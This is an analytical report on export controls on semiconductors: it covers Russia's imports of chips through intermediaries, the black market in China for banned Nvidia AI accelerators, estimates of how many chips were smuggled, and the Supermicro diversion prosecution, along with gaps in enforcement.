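The ten months of Russian imports in 2023 consisted of more than 800,000 transactions worth $8.8 billion, or about $11,000 each, which is less than the price of one high-end AI accelerator. Accelerators come from a few designers and mostly go into data centres, yet smugglers divert whole servers of them. An amplifier or microcontroller costs a few dollars and may end up in a car, a washing machine or a missile.

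Most such chips need a licence only for a few destinations, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. A distributor can lawfully sell them to a trader in Turkey, who resells them to another. Bilousova and colleagues found that chips on their way to Russia often passed through as many as five middlemen. The chips may never have passed through customs in the manufacturer's home country. Only 8% of the chips that Russia imported from Analog Devices, and 7% of those from Texas Instruments, came from factories in the United States.

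Diverted chips are also too few to stand out in China's import figures. In 2023, Russia imported semiconductors at a rate of about $2.5 billion a year, while China imported $349 billion worth. Routing all of Russia's chips through China would have added less than 1% to China's total.

Unlike chips, machine tools are large and easy to trace, but they are the only tier of the high-priority list in which Russia's imports have grown since the ban. China makes its own machine tools, though the most precise ones still come mainly from the sanctioning countries. By contrast, Chinese brands accounted for less than 10% of Russia's Tier 1 chip imports. The allies therefore had more power over chips, which Russia could not easily replace, but were much less able to trace them.

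### What the chipmakers did

The Senate subcommittee spent a year examining four American companies whose chips often appear in Russian weapons: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Their combined shipments to Kazakhstan were over 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. Shipments to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher, and those to Turkey were 2.4 times higher. The Kazakh increase is less damning than it sounds because shipments started from a tiny base, but such rapid growth next door to a sanctioned country should have prompted questions.

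Chipmakers were slow to help trace their chips. Conflict Armament Research sends manufacturers the markings of chips it finds and asks who bought them. Texas Instruments had received over 100 such requests since August 2022 and had not given the organisation any findings by July 2024. Analog Devices had not engaged with any of the 20 it received by March 2024. Intel took between one and 14 months to reply, and AMD took three to four. None of the four companies audited the export controls of all its distributors every year. In July 2023 an informant sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes that a customer of its largest distributor was supposedly sending to Russia. Texas Instruments blocked the customer but did not audit the distributor.

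Some fairly simple measures helped. Analog Devices stopped selling to brokers and resellers and set up a team to look for suspicious orders, which blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 financial year. About $269 million of its products, measured at the much higher prices Russians paid, reached Russia in the first ten months of 2023. In early 2024 BIS gave all four companies customs data to check against their sales records, and each found customers that might be supplying Russia. The companies could have done this earlier, because the KSE Institute had published a report based on similar data in June 2023. Several banks contacted the institute to ask how they could use the information, but no chipmaker did.

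### Pressure on banks and middlemen

In December 2023 the US president signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the Treasury to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. A bank that loses access to the dollar system gives up far more than it could earn from a chip trader's account. By August 2024 EconPol had reported that payment difficulties, which the American orders had made worse, had reduced Russia's imports despite strong demand.

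The sharpest example is India, whose sales to Russia of Tier 3.A goods, which include simple electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras, rose from at most $10 million in an average month of 2023 to $69 million in June 2024. In July the US deputy Treasury secretary reportedly warned Indian banks about such trade. Sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. The timing suggests that the warning worked after a short delay, although Risinger and colleagues think that efforts to balance trade between India and Russia also played a small part.

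China has been harder to influence. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that China supplied 25–30% of Russia's listed imports before the war and now supplies 75–85%. They found no immediate rise in the premium that Russia pays China after the executive order. One would expect a rise if Chinese banks had suddenly made the trade riskier.

Governments also sanctioned the traders. By August 2024, BIS had put more than 1,000 companies and people on its restricted list over links to Russia's military, and the Treasury had sanctioned most of the largest Hong Kong chip suppliers. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned 276 Chinese companies and people and BIS listed 263, according to the American think tank CNAS (2025), though these totals include cases unrelated to Russia. New traders soon replaced the old ones. One sanctioned supplier, Tordan Industry,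 shared its Hong Kong address with a Russian firm that helps clients set up companies there.

Russia's imports from companies whose parts turn up in its weapons fell for a time, and were 40% lower in July–October 2023 than in the second half of 2022. Some of the drop may be due to concealment, because Kossek and Stewart noticed that more Russian customs records from 2023 left out the brand. Total chip imports were rising again by the end of 2023.

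### What Russian buyers paid

Bilousova and colleagues estimated that Russia paid 2.2 times as much as before for chips from Analog Devices and 2.6 times as much for those from Texas Instruments. If the prices of all its imported chips had risen similarly, the extra cost would have been about $1.1–1.3 billion in the first ten months of 2023. That total is probably too high, because part of the increase reflects a general rise in chip prices and a move to more advanced products.

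Texas Instruments and Analog Devices chips both became more expensive. Russia bought fewer Texas Instruments chips, as one would expect if the ban had restricted supply, but it bought more Analog Devices chips, which suggests that military demand was rising as well.

Risinger and Hilgenstock later found that, across the whole high-priority list, Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid in 2025. The premium was smallest for chips and communications equipment. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above world prices for most of the war. Both findings can be true. If China charges others $2 for a part and Russia $8, while the world average is $6, Russia pays four times what China's other customers pay but only 33% more than the world average. Russia also paid China a premium in 2021, before the ban, perhaps because it bought better goods or smaller quantities.

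Korhonen and Simola (2025) argue in *From sanctions to price surges* that higher prices are strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access. According to RBC-Ukraine, their study looked at machinery and found that the median price of controlled imports rose by 75% while other prices stayed stable. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the number fell by 13%, so each bearing cost about twice as much. However, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that Russia's new suppliers were on average cheaper than the old ones. EconPol's analysis suggests that they were also of lower quality, in which case prices alone would understate the damage.

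### Failure or partial success

The main argument that the controls failed is that Russia doubled its missile output with the help of chips it was not supposed to have, some of them made after the ban. Higher chip prices could hardly prevent this, because a government at war will pay slightly more for a missile. Suppose that a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 of foreign chips. If the chips become 2.6 times as expensive, the missile costs $8,000 more, an increase of less than 1%.

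Comparing imports with their pre-war level understates the effect of the controls, however. Russian weapons factories were expanding, and without a ban they would presumably have bought far more chips than in 2021. Purchases of Texas Instruments chips fell, and in 2023 imports of the wider set of military inputs were still 29% below their pre-war level. Buyers also had to accept worse goods and unfamiliar sellers. Russia's security service, the FSB, apparently ran a procurement network in Estonia, which suggests that ordinary commerce was not enough.

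The evidence suggests that the controls had a modest effect on Russia's chip supply. They caused a sharp shortage for about five months, which the stockpile softened, and after that they raised the price of chips more than they blocked supply. They were more effective where governments threatened banks in countries with little at stake in the trade. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, similarly said in October 2026 that the restrictions had an effect but not enough of one, according to BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»*.

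Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Russia pays over world prices had apparently declined in the latest months they studied, but they have not yet established why. If the decline lasts and imports do not fall, the most likely explanation is that Russia's suppliers have found cheaper and safer ways to get the goods into the country.

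## China's market for banned Nvidia chips

Chinese companies and universities have continued to buy Nvidia's AI accelerators, and computers that contain them, despite US rules that have covered both since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those rules a year later. The accelerators ought to be much easier to control than the cheap chips in Russian missiles.

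Sellers in China hardly need to hide, because reselling the chips is legal there. A smuggler who ships a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a licence breaks US law, and now Malaysian law too. US rules also apply to the dealer who resells it in Shenzhen, but American investigators have no powers there. For *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), Gamers Nexus interviewed people in the trade in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. Several of them used the same Chinese idiom, "open one eye, close one eye", which means to turn a blind eye.

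### Vendors, brokers and repair shops

Most of the vendors reporters have found are small. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips online, many with dozens to sell each month. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

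Brokers arrange the largest orders by matching Chinese buyers with suppliers abroad. One broker, who called himself William, handled a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia insisted on visiting the site to make sure the servers were properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless counts all 2,400 chips among those diverted to China.

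Grunewald and Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings offered about 1,200 chips on average and listings for individual cards about 400. Taken at face value, the listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have been advertising the same chips.

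Some buyers are public institutions. Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* used tender documents to show that universities and research institutes had obtained banned chips through resellers. C4ADS (2026) found at least 56 more banned chips in Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Companies without credentials supplied these chips as part of much larger contracts.

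Repair shops keep the chips running once they are in China. The shops that Gamers Nexus visited salvage parts from dead circuit boards and sometimes build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. Their work adds to China's usable computing power without new imports. Gamers Nexus also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships only the processors to China, and heard about a smuggler who tests chips in the back of a Prius.

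Some of the chips are resold outside China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell banned Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

### What the chips cost

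Premiums have varied widely. In 2023, Pan and Deng's *Tech war* found a vendor charging almost twice the suggested price for an A100, Nvidia's best chip before the H100. In November 2026, Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reported a far larger markup on servers with the much newer B300.

| Period | Goods | Price in China | Multiple of normal price | Source |
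|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One A100 | $17,709 | About 1.8 | Pan and Deng |
| 2024 | About 2,000 H100s | $103 million | About 2.1 | Epoch AI |
| 2024–2025 | 4,800 H100s | $230 million | About 1.3 | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | One B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | 5–6 | Ferreira |

Rental prices in 2024 suggested that older chips were plentiful in China. A server with eight A100s cost about $6 an hour to rent there and about $10 in the United States, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Many of those A100s may have been imported legally before the ban, so the low rent is weak evidence about smuggling. By June 2026 these servers were scarce. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled, to as much as $82,000,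 after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze.

Seizures alone cannot explain the size of the November 2026 premium. If handling and fines cost nothing, a smuggler who sells at 5.5 times the legal price breaks even when the authorities seize about 82% of shipments (1 − 1 ÷ 5.5). Nobody has reported losses close to that. Either the other costs of smuggling have risen sharply, or demand has jumped and those who already hold servers are making unusually large profits. The 5.5 multiple is also based on an asking price, and buyers may be paying less.

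### Why buyers prefer Nvidia

Chinese companies can legally buy domestic AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. Grunewald and Fist think that smuggling Nvidia's chips is profitable because they perform better, are available in larger numbers and have more mature software. Most AI developers use tools built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A team that switches to another chip has to adapt its code and find new bugs. Switching takes the most work for training, when thousands of chips work together for weeks and one fault can interrupt them all.

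Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This is good evidence of a preference for foreign chips but not of smuggling, because Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and could rent better chips abroad. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This isn't good evidence of smuggling either, because a developer can leave such traces by using a data centre in another country.

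### Estimating the trade from known cases

Every smuggled chip has to leave the authorised supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the trade twice, once from cases of diversion outside China and once from sales inside it. It measured both in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. It counted an A100 as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half.

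The diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, the smallest of which involves a student and six A100s. Together, the cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two make up almost 90% of the total: the US prosecution over servers built by Supermicro (141,000) and the missing chips of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000).

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage or in a data centre that nobody checked, so Epoch AI modelled the number that reached China as anywhere from zero to 50,000. C4ADS adds that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show where the chips are. For the Supermicro case, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China.

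Epoch AI then reduced the total by a further 20% or so for false or exaggerated reports, and divided it by the share of smuggling that it thought journalists and investigators had detected. Its central assumption was 25%. A simplified version, using the midpoint of each range, goes as follows:

141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

The full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total and repeats this many times. It gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

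### How the detection rate drives the total

Almost all of that interval can come from the detection rate alone. If the 153,000 stays fixed, the totals are:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

The result is most sensitive to the rate when the rate is low. Lowering it from 80% to 70% adds about 27,000, while lowering it from 20% to 10% adds 765,000. Epoch AI gives its 90% range for the rate as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note, but the discrepancy matters little because the median is nearly the same.

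Epoch AI based the 25% detection rate on evidence from other crimes, influenced by estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud come to light. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because one discovery can expose years of earlier transactions. This also means that the detection rate differs from a smuggler's risk of interception. Investigators may eventually learn of about a quarter of the trade while customs officers stop only a few per cent of it. Chips that investigators discover later have usually been running in China for a long time.

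Applying a single detection rate to all cases is crude. Investigators are probably more likely to find large schemes, which leave more invoices, shipping records and disgruntled employees than small ones. Suppose they find half of the schemes on the scale of Supermicro and Megaspeed but only a tenth of the smaller ones. The calculation then gives about 500,000. This total is not far from Epoch AI's median, but roughly half of it comes from small schemes, which implies a very different market.

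A few large cases also make the estimate unstable. Before the Supermicro charges became public, the same calculation with a 25% detection rate would have given about 274,000, less than half the later figure. An analyst might have assumed a lower rate then, but would have had little basis for choosing one.

### Estimating the trade from sales in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips that each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI followed Grunewald and Fist in assuming 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. These ranges are so wide that the sensible middle is the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the bottom of the range as it is smaller than the top. This gives about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom reporters could find, since some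 buyers arrange their own imports:

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024

The full model allows for a few very large vendors, which raises the total. For 2025, it uses a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also assumes individual vendors could sell much more from April to July, when a new US ban on the H20 increased demand. Its median estimate for both years combined is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

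Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion, and arrived at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The combined interval is narrower than either of the original ones, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are largely independent. But both methods rely partly on the same newspaper stories, and some orders appear in both sets of evidence, so the interval is probably too narrow.

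### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist had earlier modelled smuggling through shell companies and through cloud companies that serve as fronts. They estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, which would have been about 10% of the computing power for training AI models that the country acquired that year. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used their figure as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

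| Period and unit | Earlier estimate (90% interval) | Epoch AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | Combined: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch AI assumed that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while the CNAS model used 67%. Epoch AI also assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer Blackwell chips. The estimates' agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

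The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s on the network of state-owned China Telecom, Liu reported in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Nvidia responded by calling chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is compatible with Epoch AI's median estimate, which is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but a quantity that hardly matters to Nvidia's sales can still matter a great deal to China.

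Counts of documented shipments are much lower than any of these estimates. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of banned Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. It could count only shipments whose records named the chips, and smugglers have reason to leave the names out.

### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records

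Trade statistics provide a way to check for smuggling without relying on journalists or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because a smuggler has to mislead customs in the country of departure but can often declare the servers truthfully in China. Russian import records exceeded exporters' reports for a similar reason.

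The alleged Supermicro diversion involved $2.5 billion of servers containing 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $17,700 each. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. If Chinese importers declared resale prices twice as high, it would pay for only about 90,000. These chips shouldn't be added to Epoch AI's estimate, since the same servers may appear in both.

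Malaysian customs officers have since caught exporters using false labels. In June 2026 they seized 72 server units declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers labelled as electric components. Labels like these would keep the goods out of Malaysia's recorded server exports. However, Malaysia only began requiring permits for American AI chips in 2025, so exporters had less reason to deceive its customs officers during much of the period Juniewicz studied.

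The gap may also have innocent causes. Malaysia may record a server as an export to Hong Kong, while mainland customs record Malaysia as its origin. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that trade through Hong Kong has long made US import figures exceed China's reported exports. Tom's Hardware points out that customs categories do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, so some of the gap may be ordinary computers that the two countries classify differently. Importers also tend to include freight and insurance in the value of goods, but this usually adds only a few per cent and could not explain a sixfold difference.

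Malaysia had enough servers to divert. Taiwan's monthly exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Exports in that last month alone equalled more than half of the two-year gap. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, so most of these machines may have stayed in the country.

### Renting chips abroad

All three estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not the banned chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent over the internet. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this practice as generally legal if the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on the best Nvidia chips without smuggling them.

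In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. The drives held 4.8 million gigabytes of training data, which would take about 44 days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The engineers planned to train models on rented servers and take the finished models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025).

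In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if those companies received the chips elsewhere. Genuine data-centre operators headquartered in other countries did not have to shut down their existing operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts renting as well. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts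 the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s for one data centre or a linked group. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Prices in China were rising before the rule. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, and a rack of B300s was selling for $2.8 million on the black market, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Stan reported the vendor GPU Mart's claim that the new rule then caused a surge in B300 sales. If sales and prices both rose, demand from companies losing their rented chips is a more likely cause than stricter border checks. However, GPU Mart benefits if buyers hurry,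 and many existing rental services can continue until the 90 days end in February 2027.

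## The Super Micro case and the gaps in enforcement

One criminal case, over servers made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), accounts for half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known diversions. Prosecutors in New York filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". They did not charge Supermicro.

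### What prosecutors allege

Most of what the public knows about the scheme comes from prosecutors' allegations, which no jury has yet tested. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of these in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which disguised them and sent them on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that Supermicro would approve the orders. Nobody involved had a licence to export the servers to China.

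Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. In March, prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million of servers, a fifth of the two years' purchases, went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They gave no figure for other periods, though press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. If the $510 million of servers had the same average price per unit of computing power as the whole order, they contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The United States had just extended its licence requirement to the H20, which increased demand for smuggled chips and may explain why the servers were shipped so quickly.

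The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas. Some were in a warehouse rented by Company-1 when Supermicro audited it in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China. In December 2025 Sun helped stage replicas for a US Department of Commerce inspection and made false statements to the department's officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. The charges followed three months later, so the replicas may not have fooled the government for long, but by then the servers sent in the spring had probably been in China for more than half a year.

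### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter to the defence. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

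On 8 December prosecutors announced a new indictment that adds a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links the scheme to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose missing chips make up another large part of Epoch AI's list. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. They say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao and Chang are at large.

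The new charges may also affect the estimates of total smuggling. Epoch AI counted the Supermicro and Megaspeed diversions as separate cases. If some of the same servers appear in both, its total is too high.

### Other prosecutions

Earlier American cases were smaller. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips*. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving about $160 million of chips.

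The Washington Times (2026) reported charges in Atlanta against three men who allegedly planned to send servers to China through Thailand. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official alleged that the owner had sold the technology to the Chinese government. If so, the buyer may have cared less about price than a company would.

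Taiwan has begun its own prosecutions. Its authorities made their first raids in May 2026, and in August prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

| Charges | Goods | Alleged route | Defendants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, March and December 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One pleaded guilty, one awaits trial, two are at large | U.S. Department of Justice, The Korea Times |
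| Atlanta, March 2026 | About $170 million of servers | Thailand | Three charged | The Washington Times |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China | Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong, or direct | Nine charged | ABC News |
| California, October 2026 | Over $300 million of servers | Third countries | One arrested | U.S. Department of Justice |

Investigations are long compared with the useful life of a chip. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges, and the Atlanta one around May 2023, 34 months before. Nvidia released a new generation of accelerators in the meantime.

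### The sale

The first check on a server sale is the seller's due diligence, its effort to find out who the customer is and how they will use the goods. In the Supermicro case, the compliance team relied on records that senior colleagues had allegedly helped to falsify. In Taiwan, prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the B300s. If these allegations are true, asking customers tougher questions would not have been enough, because people inside the companies knew which answers would be accepted.

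The Keelung prosecutors' document also mentions a requirement that staff visit any customer who buys more than eight high-end AI servers. One group of exactly eight servers in the case went to China through Japan and Hong Kong. An order of that size would not have required a visit, though that may be a coincidence.

Company-1's explanation that it was storing its servers should have raised suspicion by itself. Accelerators lose value quickly and earn nothing in a warehouse. At 2024 US rental prices, even a thousand old servers with eight A100s each would have brought in almost $90 million a year if customers had used them constantly. A cloud company might store machines for a few months while it waits for a building or a power connection, but it could show a contract for either.

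### Export and transit

Exporters declare what they are sending, to whom and where. Customs officers can check the first destination fairly easily, but in the New York case that part of the declaration was apparently true, since the servers did go to Taiwan and then to Company-1. The alleged lie was about what would happen to the servers next, which an officer in an American port had little means of discovering.

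Countries along the route could have stopped the servers, but for much of this period their laws gave them little reason to. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. Fraud charges let a country act against smugglers without adopting American export law, but prosecutors have to prove that somebody lied to the seller, which could be difficult if the seller's staff helped with the lie.

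Malaysia has gone further, requiring its own permit for American AI chips and making the seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport. In Taiwan, prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine defendants, while conspiring to violate the US export control law carries up to 20 years. A smuggler who can choose where to take the greatest risks will therefore take them in the transit country, unless smugglers are much more likely to be caught there.

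The Taiwanese case suggests that it can be. Of the 130 servers, 56 (43%) never left the island, whereas Grunewald and Aird had assumed in 2023 that smugglers lose about 2% of their chips in transit. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because it uses a single case that the authorities discovered, and most smugglers may lose nothing. Even losses this large might not deter smugglers at recent prices. If B300 servers sell in China for 5.5 times the legal price, a smuggler who loses 43% of them still takes in about three times what they all cost (0.57 × 5.5 ≈ 3.1).

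The US government has responded by focusing on particular countries. Its November 2026 rule on remote access also targets shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). Thailand and Indonesia appear as transit countries in the Atlanta and Taiwanese cases. The rule does not list Japan, though eight of the servers in the Taiwanese case passed through that country. Smugglers could use such routes more as the others become harder.

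### Installation and the shortage of inspectors

An inspector can visit a data centre to check whether the servers are there, but few servers are ever checked this way. BIS is responsible for these end-use checks and for investigating every other kind of controlled good. Company-1's purchases alone were worth about 45 times the $55 million that BIS had for enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

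The bureau may not get more money. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports growing objections from both parties in Congress to proposed cuts in its budget. Money is also not the only problem. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that some former Commerce Department officials allege that under Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. If they are right, more inspectors might only have produced more evidence that the department did not act on.

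Inspectors also need to visit while the servers are still there. The two known inspections in the Supermicro case took place about three and seven months after the large shipments of spring 2025. A visit after the servers have gone can lead to a prosecution, but it recovers no chips, and by then the smuggler has usually been paid.

### What Supermicro and Nvidia reply

Supermicro says it is not a defendant and the case has not affected its operations. It dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two after the charges. In a March statement published by KEYT, the company said it had a robust compliance programme and was cooperating fully with investigators. It later attributed the arrests of two former employees in Taiwan to its cooperation with the authorities there.

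The indictment partly supports Supermicro, because it describes the compliance team as a target of the deception. But a compliance programme is supposed to catch dishonest employees as well as dishonest customers, and this one let a single customer buy $2.5 billion of servers over two years. The August 2025 audit shows that Supermicro carried out physical checks. A trial might reveal whether it had reason to check much earlier.

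Nvidia's main defence is that it cannot see what happens to its products after they leave authorised channels. On 1 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). After 11 hours of questioning he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). A week later prosecutors alleged that the defendants in New York had diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf.

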